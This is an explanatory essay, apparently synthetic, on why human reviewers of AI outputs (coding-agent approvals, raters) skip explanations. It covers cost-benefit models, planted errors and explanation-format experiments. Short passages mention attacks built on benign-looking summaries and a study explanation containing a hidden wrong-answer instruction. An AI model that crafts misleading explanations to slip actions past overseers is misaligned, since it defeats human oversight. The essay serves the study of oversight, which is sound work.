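# Designing AI explanations for overseers who are unmotivated to read them

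## What overseers are asked to do, and what it means not to read

In human oversight of AI, a person (the overseer, or reviewer) checks what an AI system recommends, produces or is about to do, and can accept, change or reject it. The output often comes with an explanation, which many reviewers do not read. "Explanation" here means anything shown alongside the output to help the reviewer judge it, such as reasons, highlighted passages, sources, a plan or a summary of changes.

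Programmers who work with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on a user's computer, do this kind of checking all day. In manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code waits for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. A programmer who has set it to fix a bug might see two hundred requests in an afternoon, each with a line on what the command is for, such as listing the files in a folder, running the tests, or installing a package. One or two would do damage, for example by deleting work that exists nowhere else. The programmer wants the bug fixed, has seen the last sixty requests turn out fine, and clicks approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day and approve 97% of them, though most of the commands are probably safe and routine. In August 2026, Anthropic began to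 give most of these approvals to an automated check by default for individual and team subscribers.

### What the check is for

The most obvious reason for a human check is to catch errors before they do harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes reducing risk to be the main objective of oversight, but also records other hopes, such as that people will handle unusual cases better than a machine does. A check also settles who answers for the result, since an organisation can point to the person who approved it. Sometimes the law requires a check, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. A check can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If the person who signs never looked, the organisation still has someone to hold responsible, but the check catches no errors. Critics of oversight worry that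 it may mostly serve to legitimise flawed systems.

Developers also use human judgement to train AI systems. In a common method, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgements at every stage of this work, from curating data to auditing finished systems, and list limited attention and throughput among its five bottlenecks. Carelessness can do more harm in training than in ordinary use. A rater who approves a bad answer without checking it helps teach the model to give more like it, so the harm isn't limited to one project, as it is when a programmer approves a bad command. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes how errors that raters make under time pressure end up in the trained system.

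Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only with the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation (which they call epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Explanations mainly help with knowledge. They can show a reviewer what a system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would prevent it. They do not by themselves make reviewers want to know these things, although a format that makes checking quicker may lead more of them to check.

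An overseer can also read an explanation without checking the output. The explanation usually comes from the system under review and can repeat the output's errors, or an attacker may have shaped it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks built on benign-looking summaries. A reviewer who believes such a summary lets the bad action through, as does one who never opened it.

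### Overreliance and underreliance

A reviewer can err by accepting incorrect AI advice or by rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, defines the first as overreliance and the second as underreliance.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
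| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

Each of the two mistakes is a rate within its own row. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and underreliance is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes. The error rate is the share of all items that are in fact wrong. If *e* stands for the error rate, *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance, then

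approval rate = *e* × *o* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *u*).

When errors are rare, the first term almost vanishes, and we can infer very little about overreliance from the approval rate. If 10 of 1,000 requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 990. A reviewer who approves everything is correct on 99% of the items but has an overreliance of 100%. A reviewer who rejects ten requests at random also approves 990, but nine times out of ten catches none of the errors.

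The table leaves out what the reviewer would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a finer measure, in which people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Overreliance means giving up a right first answer for wrong advice, and correct reliance on the AI means giving up a wrong first answer for right advice. The other two outcomes cover people who kept their first answer, rightly or wrongly. This measure isolates the influence of the advice, but it needs a first answer, and a person clicking through approvals never forms one. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) likewise compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached unaided. Where the two are about equally good, following the advice does no extra harm even if it is wrong. The simple table suits approval work better because the outcome that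 matters there is whether the bad command ran.

### Terms for inattention, and for the people prone to it

Two of the field's older terms, automation complacency and automation bias, come from research on pilots and plant operators. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures, usually after it has worked well for a while. For example, a programmer might stop looking at the agent's activity because the past week went smoothly. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a programmer accepts the agent's report that the tests passed without opening the results, which are a click away. The two overlap a good deal. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both, including those that found complacency when other tasks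 compete for the operator's attention, and proposed a single model to explain both phenomena.

Rubber-stamping means routinely approving items without examining them, whatever the reason. One cause is approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they face one after another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

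Two personality measures also matter, because some people read when others do not. Need for cognition is how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, and conscientiousness covers diligence, order and dutifulness. Someone with a high need for cognition may read an explanation because it is interesting, while a conscientious person may read a dull one because it is part of the job. Sterz and colleagues expect conscientious overseers to do better, but they support this with a plausible argument rather than a measurement. They treat motivation separately, as whatever starts and sustains effort towards a goal, and it depends on the job as well as the person.

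### Three reviewers who look alike

Suppose three programmers each approve two hundred requests in a row, at a second or two apiece.

One of the programmers cannot judge the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for permission to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Studying the prompt for longer would not help, because it shows the command but not how the command would affect the user's files. This programmer needs better information or more training.

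Another overseer could judge the requests but does not try. He knows the programming language, the script is short, and opening it would take a minute. He doesn't open it because checking is tedious, errors are rare, and he faces little consequence for missing one. He is the unmotivated overseer. The design problem is what to show him, and under what conditions, so that he still catches the errors that matter.

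The last programmer skips the explanation sensibly, because she recognises at a glance that the command only lists files. She would stop at a command to delete a folder. Whether skipping is sensible has to be judged by the interests of the people the check protects, since a reviewer who bears none of the loss may have good reasons of their own never to read anything.

The sensible programmer and the unmotivated one differ in how they would treat a dangerous request, and an ordinary afternoon may not include one. Outcomes don't reveal the difference early either, because review can become reflexive long before any failure gets through, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes some warning signs. One is review time that falls while the approval rate stays level, but that can also happen when a person has learned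 to recognise harmless commands. Review time that fails to rise as the agent's work gets more complex is harder to explain innocently.

Planted errors, which are known errors put into the review stream to see who catches them, give more direct evidence. But a programmer may miss one because they can't judge the command, because they aren't trying, or because they sensibly pay little attention to a kind of command that is nearly always safe. To tell inability from lack of effort, an experimenter has to change the stakes. If a reward for catching errors raises detection, the programmers already had the ability. If it doesn't, they may lack the ability, or the reward may have been too small.

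The distinction affects blame as well as design. For Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control, so a programmer who cannot judge is not responsible for what he misses, while one who does not try is responsible and still ineffective. In practice the two are harder to separate. If a job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, self-control fails first, and Sterz and colleagues leave open whether carelessness learned from a reliable system is a failure of self-control or of intention. Human-factors researchers have long been wary of accusing operators of complacency. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in *Complacency* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, objected that the label blames the operator for what may be poor system design. "Unmotivated" is likewise best read as describing a person in a particular job, since the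 same programmer may read every line when the code is going to run on his own bank account.

### Bainbridge and the monitoring problem

The worry is much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, argued that automation tends to leave people the work they do worst. Designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators are left mainly to watch the machine and take over when it fails, work that Bainbridge called "very boring but very responsible". But experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators must also judge whether the machine is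 doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do.

She also speculated that displays requiring no thought from the operator may leave him knowing less about the plant, because people remember information better the more they have had to process its meaning. She acknowledged that such displays support fast reactions. Her doubt applies to explanations as well.

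Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a very similar difficulty in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*. An auditor looking for rare failures by an AI system may face a stream of data that is "nearly all fine", which makes it hard to stay attentive.

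The parallel is limited because Bainbridge's operator watches dials and may not notice a change, whereas the programmer cannot miss an approval prompt. Work stops until he answers it, though he can answer without examining it. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention also applies to people who are trying hard, so it cannot by itself explain why people who aren't trying fail to read.

### Kinds of evidence

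Theory can predict who will skip an explanation by working out when reading it is worth the effort, but it cannot establish that people behave that way. Laboratory experiments can test the prediction. Experimenters know which outputs are wrong, so they can measure overreliance directly, and they can change one feature of an explanation or one step of the procedure at a time. But participants know they are being studied, usually work for a short while, and often see far more errors than a working reviewer would. Studies of long monitoring tasks reproduce the tedium and rare errors of real work, and some also measure personality. Experiments with pay, accountability and planted errors come closest to distinguishing people who cannot check the outputs from people who can but don't.

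Logs from software tools and records from content moderation, where workers decide which posts break a platform's rules, come from people doing their actual jobs. As in the arithmetic above, though, usually nobody has established which of the approved items were wrong, so researchers can measure approval rates and review times from these records but only occasionally overreliance. Proposals to redesign the review process, or to drop the human check from parts of it, are mostly arguments that draw on these other sources. Tutoring research isn't about oversight, but students skip explanations too, and a later test can measure what they failed to learn.

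## Theory: when reading an explanation is worth the reviewer's effort

A programmer who approves a script without opening it saves a minute and usually loses nothing. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) explain overreliance through choices like this one. People do check AI output when it matters to them. For example, hardly anyone answers an important email from their boss with a suggested auto-reply. This suggests that overreliance is less inevitable than it seemed when other researchers attributed it to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

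### Costs and benefits

On this account, a reviewer can do the task alone, verify the AI's output, or simply accept it. Doing the task alone takes the most effort. Accepting takes almost none, but the reviewer is then wrong whenever the AI is. Verifying falls in between, and an explanation may make it easier. People weigh the demands of each option, such as time and mental effort, against benefits such as pay or professional pride, and choose whichever seems best to them. Vasconcelos and colleagues think much of this weighing is subconscious.

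An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes verifying more attractive than the alternatives. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that so many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, reading the AI's argument for its answer takes about as long as reading the passage. They predicted that explanations would help more when the task is harder and when the explanation is easier to follow, and that people would overrely less when a right answer pays better. They tested these predictions in experiments with mazes.

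Their framework is verbal, but a simple rule captures the part of it that matters most for approval work. A reviewer reads the explanation if

error rate × chance that reading catches the error × reviewer's own stake > verification cost.

The stake is what the reviewer personally loses if a wrong output gets through. The rule is a simplification because it compares only reading the explanation with accepting the output, and it measures everything in money.

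Suppose 2% of a coding agent's requests are wrong, reading the explanation catches 60% of the wrong ones, and a missed error costs the programmer $5 worth of trouble. Reading is then worth 0.02 × 0.60 × $5 = $0.06 to him per request. If it takes a minute and his time is worth $15 an hour, reading costs $0.25, so he skips it. But if a missed error costs his employer $500, the same reading is worth $6 to the employer. At these prices, the programmer would read only if more than about 8% of requests were wrong, while his employer would want him to read even if only one in a thousand were.

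Several changes would make him choose to read. If a better explanation cut the check to 12 seconds, reading would cost $0.05 and just be worth it. Planted errors that raised the error rate to 10% would make reading worth $0.30, provided he could not tell them from real errors and lost as much by missing them. His employer could also raise his stake, but a full minute of reading would pay off only if the stake reached about $21.

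The rule is easy to misapply because the chance of catching an error should include only the increase from reading. If a glance at the command already catches half the errors, and reading raises that to 60%, reading is worth one cent. The reviewer acts on his own estimate of the error rate, which may be far from the true rate. The rule also leaves out the risk that an explanation misleads him into rejecting a correct output.

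Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formal treatment of the choice between accepting the AI's answer and working out one's own. Let *P*(AI) and *P*(H) be the chances that the AI and the human are right, λ the cost of the human's effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ / (γ + β).

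If the effort costs $0.25, and the reward and penalty add up to $5, the last term is 0.05. A person who would be right 95% of the time then defers to any AI that is right at least 90% of the time. He knows that the AI is less accurate, but accepts its answer because the extra accuracy isn't worth the work, not because he is biased. Telling him more about the AI's weaknesses would not change his mind.

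### When a better AI gets less scrutiny

Reading an explanation becomes less valuable as the AI's error rate falls. Miller (2020) describes an economic model by Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans of how this affects organisations. In the model, an organisation decides how good an AI to use and whether the AI or a person has the final say. People work harder to gather information when the decision is theirs. So an organisation may benefit from leaving a person in charge even where the AI would decide better, and improving the AI can hurt the organisation if people respond by making less effort.

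When the programmer's AI is wrong 10% of the time, reading an explanation is worth $0.30 to him, so he reads. He catches 60% of the errors, which leaves undetected errors in 4% of all requests. When the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, reading is worth $0.15, so he stops, and undetected errors rise to 5% of requests. At $500 an error, the more accurate AI costs his employer an extra $5 per request, far more than the minute it saves is worth.

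But the less accurate AI is preferable only if the more accurate one would do worse without review than the less accurate one does with it. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time, for example, does better without review than the AI that is wrong 10% of the time does with review. The organisation must also have no easier way to get people to read explanations. Planted errors are an attractive alternative because they raise the error rate that reviewers face without letting more real errors through.

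Athey, Bryan and Gans also consider an "antagonistic" AI, which motivates people by disagreeing with them. In Miller's example, a manager who prefers to hire people like himself works with an AI trained to be unbiased. He now has to read all the applications to argue for the candidates he favours. The company gets the effort it wanted, but his bias may still affect who is hired if he makes the final decision.

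Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found a similar problem with pay, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, so a firm may rationally delay adopting a better AI, drop the human check, or prefer a less reliable system. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved more generally that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This is because the reviewer's effort changes the answer only when the AI is wrong. With a fixed bonus per correct answer, a firm that halves the AI's error rate must double the bonus to get the same effort.

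The same result holds for random spot checks of ordinary items, because a reviewer who accepts everything still passes nearly all of them. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. The incentive then depends on how often the organisation plants errors rather than on how often the AI makes them. Their proof assumes that reviewers know the rates and respond rationally, and they acknowledge that in practice it matters whether reviewers can tell planted errors from real ones.

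Errors that are rare overall can be common in particular places. The Wharton article recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. If all of the coding agent's errors fall within a tenth of its requests, and the programmer can recognise that tenth, perhaps because those commands delete files, the error rate there is 20%. Reading is then worth $0.60, so it makes sense for him to read those requests and skip the rest.

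Qi and Wang (2026) are more optimistic about better AI in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker divides limited time among projects. If he judges the AI's ability correctly, he spends less effort on each project as the AI improves and completes more of them, so total output rises. Output can fall only when he overestimates the AI and withdraws too much effort. Qi and Wang disagree with Athey, Bryan and Gans largely because the workers in their models want different things. Qi and Wang's worker cares about total output, so he cuts back where effort adds little. The programmer with a $5 stake in a $500 error cuts back much sooner, even if he knows the AI's error rate exactly.

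*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) applies the theory of rational inattention, in which people decide how much information to gather when attention takes effort. AI advice can make their final decisions worse because they gather less information themselves. They may still be better off overall because they save effort. A reviewer's satisfaction with an AI tool is therefore poor evidence that it has improved the reviewer's decisions.

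### Explanations that allow a check

The effort needed to verify an AI's answer depends heavily on what the explanation contains. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Most explanations in the research literature instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

The main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way out and highlights the path. Finding a path through a large maze is slow, but checking a highlighted one for walls is quick. The person does not have to trust the AI, because they can see whether the path is valid. NP-complete problems are similar, in that finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is fast.

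Whether an explanation lets the reader check an AI's answer depends on the task as well as the format. Suppose the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the words that most influenced its answer. The reader sees praise for the special effects and agrees, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, which the highlights don't show. Fok and Weld call such cases "plausible but wrong". Highlighting works much better for a question like where Einstein was born, if the highlighted sentence comes from a trusted source and contains the answer.

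Whether an explanation helps a reviewer check an answer can depend as much on the question as on the task. If an AI names the nearest of three exits from a maze and shows only the path to that one, the reviewer cannot tell whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to all three would help. Checking an explanation may also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. If a highlighted path runs through a wall, the path is clearly wrong, but the maze may still have a way out, so the reviewer still has to solve it himself.

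Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments, looking for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The team did so in all five results where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. In the other 24, the team failed to do so 21 times, and in the remaining three it did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known. Tasks with checkable answers may also differ in other ways from tasks such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, where nobody can be certain of the answer.

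The results of a later paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), fit the argument. On items where people saw an AI's two best guesses, the guesses helped when checking them took less effort than doubting one's own first answer, for instance when they narrowed a long text to one specific hypothesis. They failed to help when checking took more effort, or when a wrong guess was distracting enough to override careful reasoning.

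If a coding agent asks to delete a folder and explains that "this folder contains only temporary files", the programmer must take that on trust. He can check a list of the files in the folder that marks any with no copy elsewhere, as long as ordinary software, not the agent, produces the list. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation reflects the AI's actual reasoning, because a reviewer who can confirm the answer from the evidence can use that answer however the AI reached it. They allow that faithful explanations may matter more for finding faults in the system or learning its limits over time.

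### Quick rules about when to trust the AI

This assumes that reviewers respond, at least roughly, to the effort and benefits of checking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, doubt that people think even that much about each item. They start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful analysis (System 2). People make most daily decisions using System 1, and usually do well enough.

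According to Buçinca and colleagues, people rarely analyse individual AI recommendations and instead apply a general rule about whether and when to follow the AI. After sixty harmless requests, the programmer's rule might be to trust this agent with anything to do with tests, so he does not consider the odds that request sixty-one is wrong. An explanation may affect his rule even if he doesn't read it, because offering explanations makes the AI seem competent. This would account for experiments in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality.

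General rules for when to rely on an AI can be sensible. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by the strategy behind it rather than by the outcome of a single case. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI almost never gives a false "yes" can scrutinize only its "no" answers. The danger is that people will also apply a rule formed on ordinary cases to an unusual one.

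If reviewers approve out of habit, a clearer explanation won't help, because they approve before reading it. Buçinca and colleagues therefore favour cognitive forcing, which means adding interface steps that make people think before they accept, such as having them decide first or wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues also expect these steps to reduce overreliance, but because they make accepting take more effort.

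### Motivation and ability together

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a related theory from the psychology of persuasion, holds that people think hard about a message only if they are both motivated and able to. Otherwise they go by surface cues, such as who is speaking or how many arguments there are. Thinking is a matter of degree, and Petty (2020) emphasises in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* that its likelihood varies with the situation.

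The classic experiments varied how much an issue mattered to people. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave undergraduates a message that went against their views, varying the strength of its arguments and the expertise of its source. The arguments' strength had more effect than the source's expertise when the issue was personally relevant, and less when it wasn't. Macmillan's textbook graph of their data, *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, shows this pattern. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found much the same with magazine advertisements in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Good arguments for a product had more effect on involved readers, while famous athletes had more effect on uninvolved ones.

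Chaiken (1980) varied how many arguments a speaker gave and how likable the speaker was. Uninvolved people were more persuaded by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one, while involved people showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Opinion changes also lasted longer when they were based on the content.

*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) applies the model to AI explanations. It suggests that people rely on surface cues while a system behaves as they expect, and think carefully about it only when it surprises them. This is a problem for oversight, because a wrong output that looks ordinary gives the reviewer no reason to think carefully. Longer explanations could make matters worse if an unmotivated reviewer takes length as a sign of quality. The analogy with persuasion is limited, though, because the persuasion experiments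 measured changes of opinion, while an overseer has to find out whether something is correct.

The model explains why a reward for catching errors could work on the programmer who doesn't try but do little for the one who cannot judge the requests.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts overlap, and the same reviewer could fit each one at different times of day. They differ most on what happens when the stakes rise, when explanations get easier to read, and when reviewers miss things without realising it.

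| | Cost-benefit account | Dual-process account | Elaboration likelihood model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher stakes for the reviewer** | More reading, once the stake outweighs the cost | Some more reading, but habits persist | More reading, which helps only those able to judge |
| **Easier explanations** | More errors caught, if checking gets cheaper | Little change unless something interrupts the habit | More errors caught by people who already want to check |
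| **Unnoticed lapses** | Mainly where stakes are low or checks are slow | Wherever a habit has formed, even if a check is quick and the stakes are high | Where motivation or ability is low and surface cues replace content |

Both the cost-benefit account and dual-process theory can explain why Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when correct answers paid more, because dual-process theory also allows people to switch to careful thinking when they have a reason. Errors that persist despite a reward are more informative. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave describe "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Paying people for each item and giving them feedback improved performance overall, but faulty AI still made them less accurate. This suggests that habit plays a role, although the cost-benefit account could also explain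 the result if the pay was too low to cover the effort.

Whether a reviewer reads an easier explanation depends a lot on whether he can see that it is easier before he decides. He notices a red warning on the command itself without choosing to look. A clear summary behind a link helps only if he opens it, and he has to guess beforehand how long it will take to read. If the last twenty explanations were long and useless, he may never find out that the new ones take five seconds. Even on the cost-benefit account, a better explanation can fail because the reviewer still expects it to be like the old ones.

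Unnoticed lapses are the hardest case to interpret. They are compatible with the cost-benefit account, which allows for subconscious weighing. But the account implies that a reviewer who learned the true odds and costs would generally stand by his decision to skip. A programmer who meant to read a dangerous command, and wrongly believes he did, would not stand by having skipped it. Shaw and Nave found that using AI raised people's confidence even after errors, which suggests that reviewers can't be relied on to report such lapses.

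Researchers could use the cost-benefit account to explain away any lapse by assuming that the check felt like too much effort. To guard against this, they need to measure that effort separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, as Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to do by asking how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Reviewers might also weigh effort against benefit once for each kind of request and then follow the result out of habit. They would behave sensibly while conditions stayed the same, but if the stakes rose or the explanations improved, they would carry on as before until something made them reconsider.

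## Experiments that change what the explanation looks like

A better explanation can only help a reviewer who looks at it, and researchers have sometimes assumed that reviewers will. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) describe an online study of explanation formats. They had assumed that participants would read every explanation, but found that many barely glanced at them.

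### Do people read at all?

Spillner and colleagues analysed the answers of 283 people who used a table of grades, credits, family background and debts to predict whether students at a Portuguese university would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only its suggestion. Others also saw which facts had counted for and against it, shown as coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text.

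In a second round of data collection, which added the bar chart and the text, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the people who saw this explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The 87% figure probably overstates how little people read explanations in general. The hidden instruction came with the easiest student in the set, and everyone had chosen the right answer before the AI agreed with them, so they had no doubts for the explanation to settle. A participant who noticed the instruction might also have hesitated to give a plainly wrong answer.

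Whatever the format, participants took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI's suggestion matched their own. Compared with a bare suggestion, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. Given the statistical model's baseline of about 4 seconds, that makes roughly 16 seconds for a text when the AI disagreed and 9 seconds when it agreed. The example text that Spillner and colleagues print has more than 250 words and takes about a minute to read, so participants mostly skimmed even the format they spent longest on.

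However, people who decided quickly were no less accurate. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People presumably decide easy cases faster, so this doesn't mean that reading makes them less accurate. Some people who decided quickly may be like the programmer who recognises a harmless command at a glance.

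Overall accuracy also does not separate out the cases that matter most for oversight, in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. In those cases, participants gave up their right answer 34% of the time. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 48% of the time.

The formats that took longest to read were also the most persuasive. When the AI disagreed with participants, their odds of switching to its answer were about 6.5 times higher with a text explanation than with no explanation, and 4.9 times higher with a bar chart. Highlighting had no clear effect, though all three formats carried the same information. Among people with no experience of AI, the text led 73.3% to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and 76.7% to abandon a wrong answer for a right one. They followed the AI more, but there was hardly any sign that they could tell when it was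 right. The estimates are rough (the 95% interval for the text runs from 2 to 22 times), and the comparison by experience was exploratory. Still, a designer who judges explanations by how long people spend on them could easily choose the one that misleads people most.

### Explanations that expose the mistake

None of Spillner's formats let participants check the answer. A reader could learn that a student's grades counted in favour of graduating and still not know whether the student graduated. In the five maze studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, participants could use the explanations to check the answer.

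The 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

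In Study 1, Vasconcelos and colleagues compared a suggestion with no explanation to a path highlighted on the maze. The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, but not detectably in easy or medium ones. They had expected no effect in easy mazes, because people can solve those about as quickly as they can check a path. They had also predicted that the path would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, and that need for cognition would change how much it helped in hard ones, but the results supported neither prediction.

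Study 2 replaced the highlighted path with a written one ("left, up, right, up"). The information was the same, but the reader had to trace it through the maze step by step. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written path than with the highlighted one. An exploratory analysis found no difference between the written path and no explanation.

The estimates below appear to be in log-odds, a statistical scale that is hard to read directly. To illustrate their size, the last column translates them by assuming that people accept half of the wrong suggestions under the less helpful condition, so its figures are not measured rates.

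| Comparison | Fall in overreliance (95% interval) | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of none, easy mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | no clear change |
| Highlighted path instead of none, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | no clear change |
| Highlighted path instead of none, hard mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| Highlighted instead of written path, medium mazes | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 16% |
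| Highlighted instead of written path, hard mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard mazes | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |

The interval for medium mazes is wide enough to include a useful effect, so that result is inconclusive rather than evidence that the path does nothing.

Study 3 tested displays meant to make the AI's mistakes impossible to miss. One stopped drawing the path where it hit a wall, and another drew the part beyond the wall in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue path accepted any of their three wrong suggestions, but a true acceptance rate of several percent could easily produce no cases in 45 chances. The path that stopped at the wall did clearly better than a bare suggestion, but not clearly better than the ordinary highlighted path.

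The software can colour the path blue only if it can detect that the AI went through a wall, in which case it could reject the suggestion instead. Marking is more useful when a program can detect something suspicious but can't determine whether it is wrong. For example, it could mark a command that would delete the only copy of a file, since only the programmer knows whether he still wants the file.

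In Study 4, 114 people each solved some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer and others for 50 cents. They overrelied less at the higher rate, and the highlighted path helped here as well. The simple rule for when reading is worthwhile shows why this result may not carry over to approval work. With a 50-cent bonus, a perfect check is worth up to 10 cents per maze if the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, but only half a cent if it is wrong once in a hundred mazes.

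In Study 5, 76 people chose repeatedly between a maze that paid 100 credits and showed only the AI's suggestion, and one that paid less but also showed an explanation. The offer changed after each choice until the person was nearly indifferent between the two. People would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. In medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents. These amounts are tiny, but they provide the separate measure of effort that the cost-benefit account needs.

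The studies are good evidence that a format can reduce overreliance if it makes a hard check quick, but weaker evidence about ordinary explanations. The mazes had definite answers, some participants enjoyed solving them, and Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a path that revealed the error. A coding agent's explanation may instead repeat the agent's error.

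### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Language models usually explain an answer with a paragraph of reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared such paragraphs with links to sources in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Each participant saw right and wrong answers presented alone, with reasons, with three links, and with both reasons and links.

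| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Reasons and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Reasons made people accept more answers of both kinds. Links moved both figures in the right direction, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. When participants got reasons as well as links, they accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when they got neither. A designer who adds a fluent summary above the evidence may therefore lose most of what the evidence gained. (People accepted wrong answers so often even without reasons because Kim and colleagues had picked questions on which the wrong answer sounds plausible.)

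Links help most when people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. Those who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 for those who didn't. When Theta was wrong, they gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. Since participants chose whether to click, some of this gap may exist because those who clicked were already more suspicious or diligent. People who clicked still got most of these questions wrong, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and links in everyday use are often worse.

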